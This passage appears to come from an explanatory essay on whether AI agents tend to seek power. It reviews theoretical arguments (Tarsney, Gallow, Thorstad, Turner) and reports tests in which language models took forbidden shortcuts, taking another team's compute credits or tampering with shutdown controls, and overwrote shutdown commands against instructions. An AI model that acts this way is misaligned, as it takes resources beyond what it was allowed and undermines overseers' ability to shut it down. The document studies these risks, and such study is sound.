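Like the observer, an agent with a short prediction horizon doesn't know the payoffs in each room. If it expects to learn them once inside, its expected payoff is 0.75 in the large room and 0.5 in the small one, so it enters the large room every time. Poor foresight therefore gives each agent a reason to choose the large room, which agents would otherwise only tend to choose.

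Limited foresight also favours general-purpose resources. Suppose a specialised machine is worth 5 in one of ten equally likely futures and nothing in the others, while the same money kept as cash is worth 1 in all ten. An agent that can't tell which future is coming keeps the cash, because the machine is worth only 0.5 on average, but it would buy the machine if it knew that the future in which the machine is useful was coming.

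In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the claim that most agents would want power, defined as the range of probabilities an agent can give to outcomes. If one choice allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, almost any agent will take it and will accept some risk to get it. In the two-room example, an agent that does not yet know the payoffs would accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending up with nothing, because 0.75 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.5.

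But Tarsney also proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of choices. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so nobody can say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The theory predicts more when an agent has a real chance of near-total power, since that position includes nearly all the options available from any other.

A short horizon can also weaken the case for hoarding. Resources kept for a distant use may decay or be stolen. If an agent has a 10% chance of losing its stock each year, the chance that it still has the stock after 20 years is 12%. *Why wait?* (2026), a theoretical paper on decisions over time, shows that uncertainty about an asset's growth has an effect like discounting the future, so greater volatility makes an agent wait less.

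Uncertainty about the risk itself has the opposite effect. Suppose the yearly chance of loss is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that the stock survives 20 years is now about 42%, almost entirely because of the 1% case. *Why wait?* also derives this effect. An agent that is very unsure of the risk may therefore have more reason to hold on to its stock for the long term than one that is certain the risk equals the average.

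Jiang and colleagues advise planning only a few steps ahead when an agent's model is poor. Such an agent also gives less weight to distant options, but this does not necessarily make it safer. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when their budget runs out. In its example, an AI assistant loses its user if the user's total satisfaction falls to zero. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 4.5.

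If satisfaction stands at 10 and one round is left, the assistant can't lose more than 10 points, however much the user suffers. For the assistant, the moderate answer averages 8 points and the riskier one 9, so it gives the riskier one. If satisfaction stands at 30 with one round left, the averages are 7 and 8, and the assistant still gambles. But if later rounds are worth more than 20 points in total, it does better with the moderate answer, which cannot end the conversation. An agent with a long horizon therefore has a reason to protect itself, but a short horizon can give it a reason to gamble when the losses fall on someone else.

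### Objections to the counting argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with almost any final goal would try to survive, keep their goals unchanged, improve their abilities and technology, and acquire resources. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested this claim by imagining a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires. In a single decision between any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow found that the agent is biased only towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

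The bias towards later choices can be strong. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one. With 100 prizes, the chance that the first is its favourite is 1%, so it will almost certainly wait. The same bias can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

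The bias against chance may also work against gathering resources, because an agent that can't see far ahead doesn't know where they will lead. In Gallow's model, when desires follow a bell curve, the spread of the values an agent might place on an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. An act with one certain outcome has a relative spread of 1, and an act spread evenly over 100 outcomes has a relative spread of 0.1. If the agent can choose between one certain act and two of these uncertain ones, it chooses the certain one about 48% of the time and each of the others about 26%. When an act unlocks many options but has unpredictable results, one bias favors it and the other counts against it. Which is stronger depends on the details of the decision.

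Gallow adds that wanting something is different from pursuing it. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few try to earn it, because it would take too much effort. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this point formally with an environment where the move that leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is best for only a third of reward functions. This can happen when the powerful position is a detour. If a hall leads to three outcomes and a side door leads directly to two of them, an agent that wants either of those two has no reason to go through the hall.

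Another problem is that the count depends on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all its states as one. In the second case, the number of states is little evidence of whether the agent would accept shutdown.

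Thorstad also objects that swapping payoffs reveals little about trained agents. Most ways of rearranging a kind person's values would make that person a criminal, but this doesn't mean the person was lucky to turn out kind. Training selects some goals far more often than others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't create bad incentives to seek power. Their theorems cover only optimal behaviour, which trained systems rarely achieve in complicated environments, and random disturbances can break the symmetry the theorems require. The counting argument is therefore a reason to check for power-seeking, but it can't give the probability that a particular system will seek power.

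### What language models have done in tests

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven office-like computer tasks. In each task, the model could follow an official procedure or take a normally forbidden shortcut. In one task it could take cloud-computing credits from another team to cover a shortfall, and in another it could tamper with the controls that were about to shut down its machine. Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions.

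The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The table shows how changes to the task affected the rate.

| Change | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | +15.7 points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 points |
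| The task is described as critical | 0 |
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful | −7.6 points |

Whether the shortcut would help affected the models' behavior, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts, but dramatic language about the stakes did not. Most of the models tried the official route first. When the researchers repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

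These tests provide less evidence about hoarding, because the models needed the extra resources for their current task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, and they did not vary how uncertain the future was. A test of this section's argument would have to offer a model resources it does not currently need, then compare cases where it can predict its later tasks with cases where it cannot.

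*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tests agents controlled by eight models on a grid where they can see only nearby energy sources. Moving uses two units of energy and staying still uses one, and an agent that runs out dies. Nobody tells the agents to survive. But a model might collect energy in such a game only because players in similar games do, so gathering alone would be weak evidence of a general drive to acquire resources.

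Shutdown tests have a similar problem. In a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, models received notice of a shutdown partway through a series of maths problems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that they sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda followed up and suggested that ambiguous instructions explained much of this, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the case for catastrophic shutdown resistance needs much more evidence.

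### Reversibility as a safeguard

The same preference for flexibility can make an agent careful. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would permanently remove some of the states the robot could reach, so under most reward functions the robot does best not to break it straight away. An agent that cannot foresee what it will want has an even stronger reason to avoid steps it can't undo.

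But an agent that keeps its own options open may limit other people's. For instance, the Environment Agency can preserve its options for a new Thames barrier by securing land that others want to build on. Even if every action is reversible for the agent, it could still hold resources that people need in the meantime.

One remedy is to make the agent count other people's options as well, though this protects people with few options much better than people with many. Suppose an agent has one option and a person has three, with random payoffs as in the two rooms. Taking two of the person's options raises the agent's expected best payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the person's from 0.75 to 0.5. If the agent gives the person's loss more weight than its own gain, it leaves the options alone. But if the person has six options, losing two lowers their expected best payoff by only about 0.06, and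 the agent will take them unless it gives the person's loss more than four times the weight of its own gain.

Designers could go further and build an agent whose goal is to increase people's power. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents that maximised a person's ability to influence events were helpful, while agents that minimised it were hostile. But even a helpful agent may end up with a lot of power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. It gives its owner the switches the owner can operate and keeps the rest, because handing those over would only delay opening the next box. If each box holds ten switches and the owner can use four, the robot controls 60 switches after ten boxes and the owner 40.

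The robot in this model sometimes presses a switch it should not. If a growing share of the switches could destroy the world, the expected loss from these mistakes eventually outweighs what the owner gains from another box, and the robot no longer has a reason to open one.
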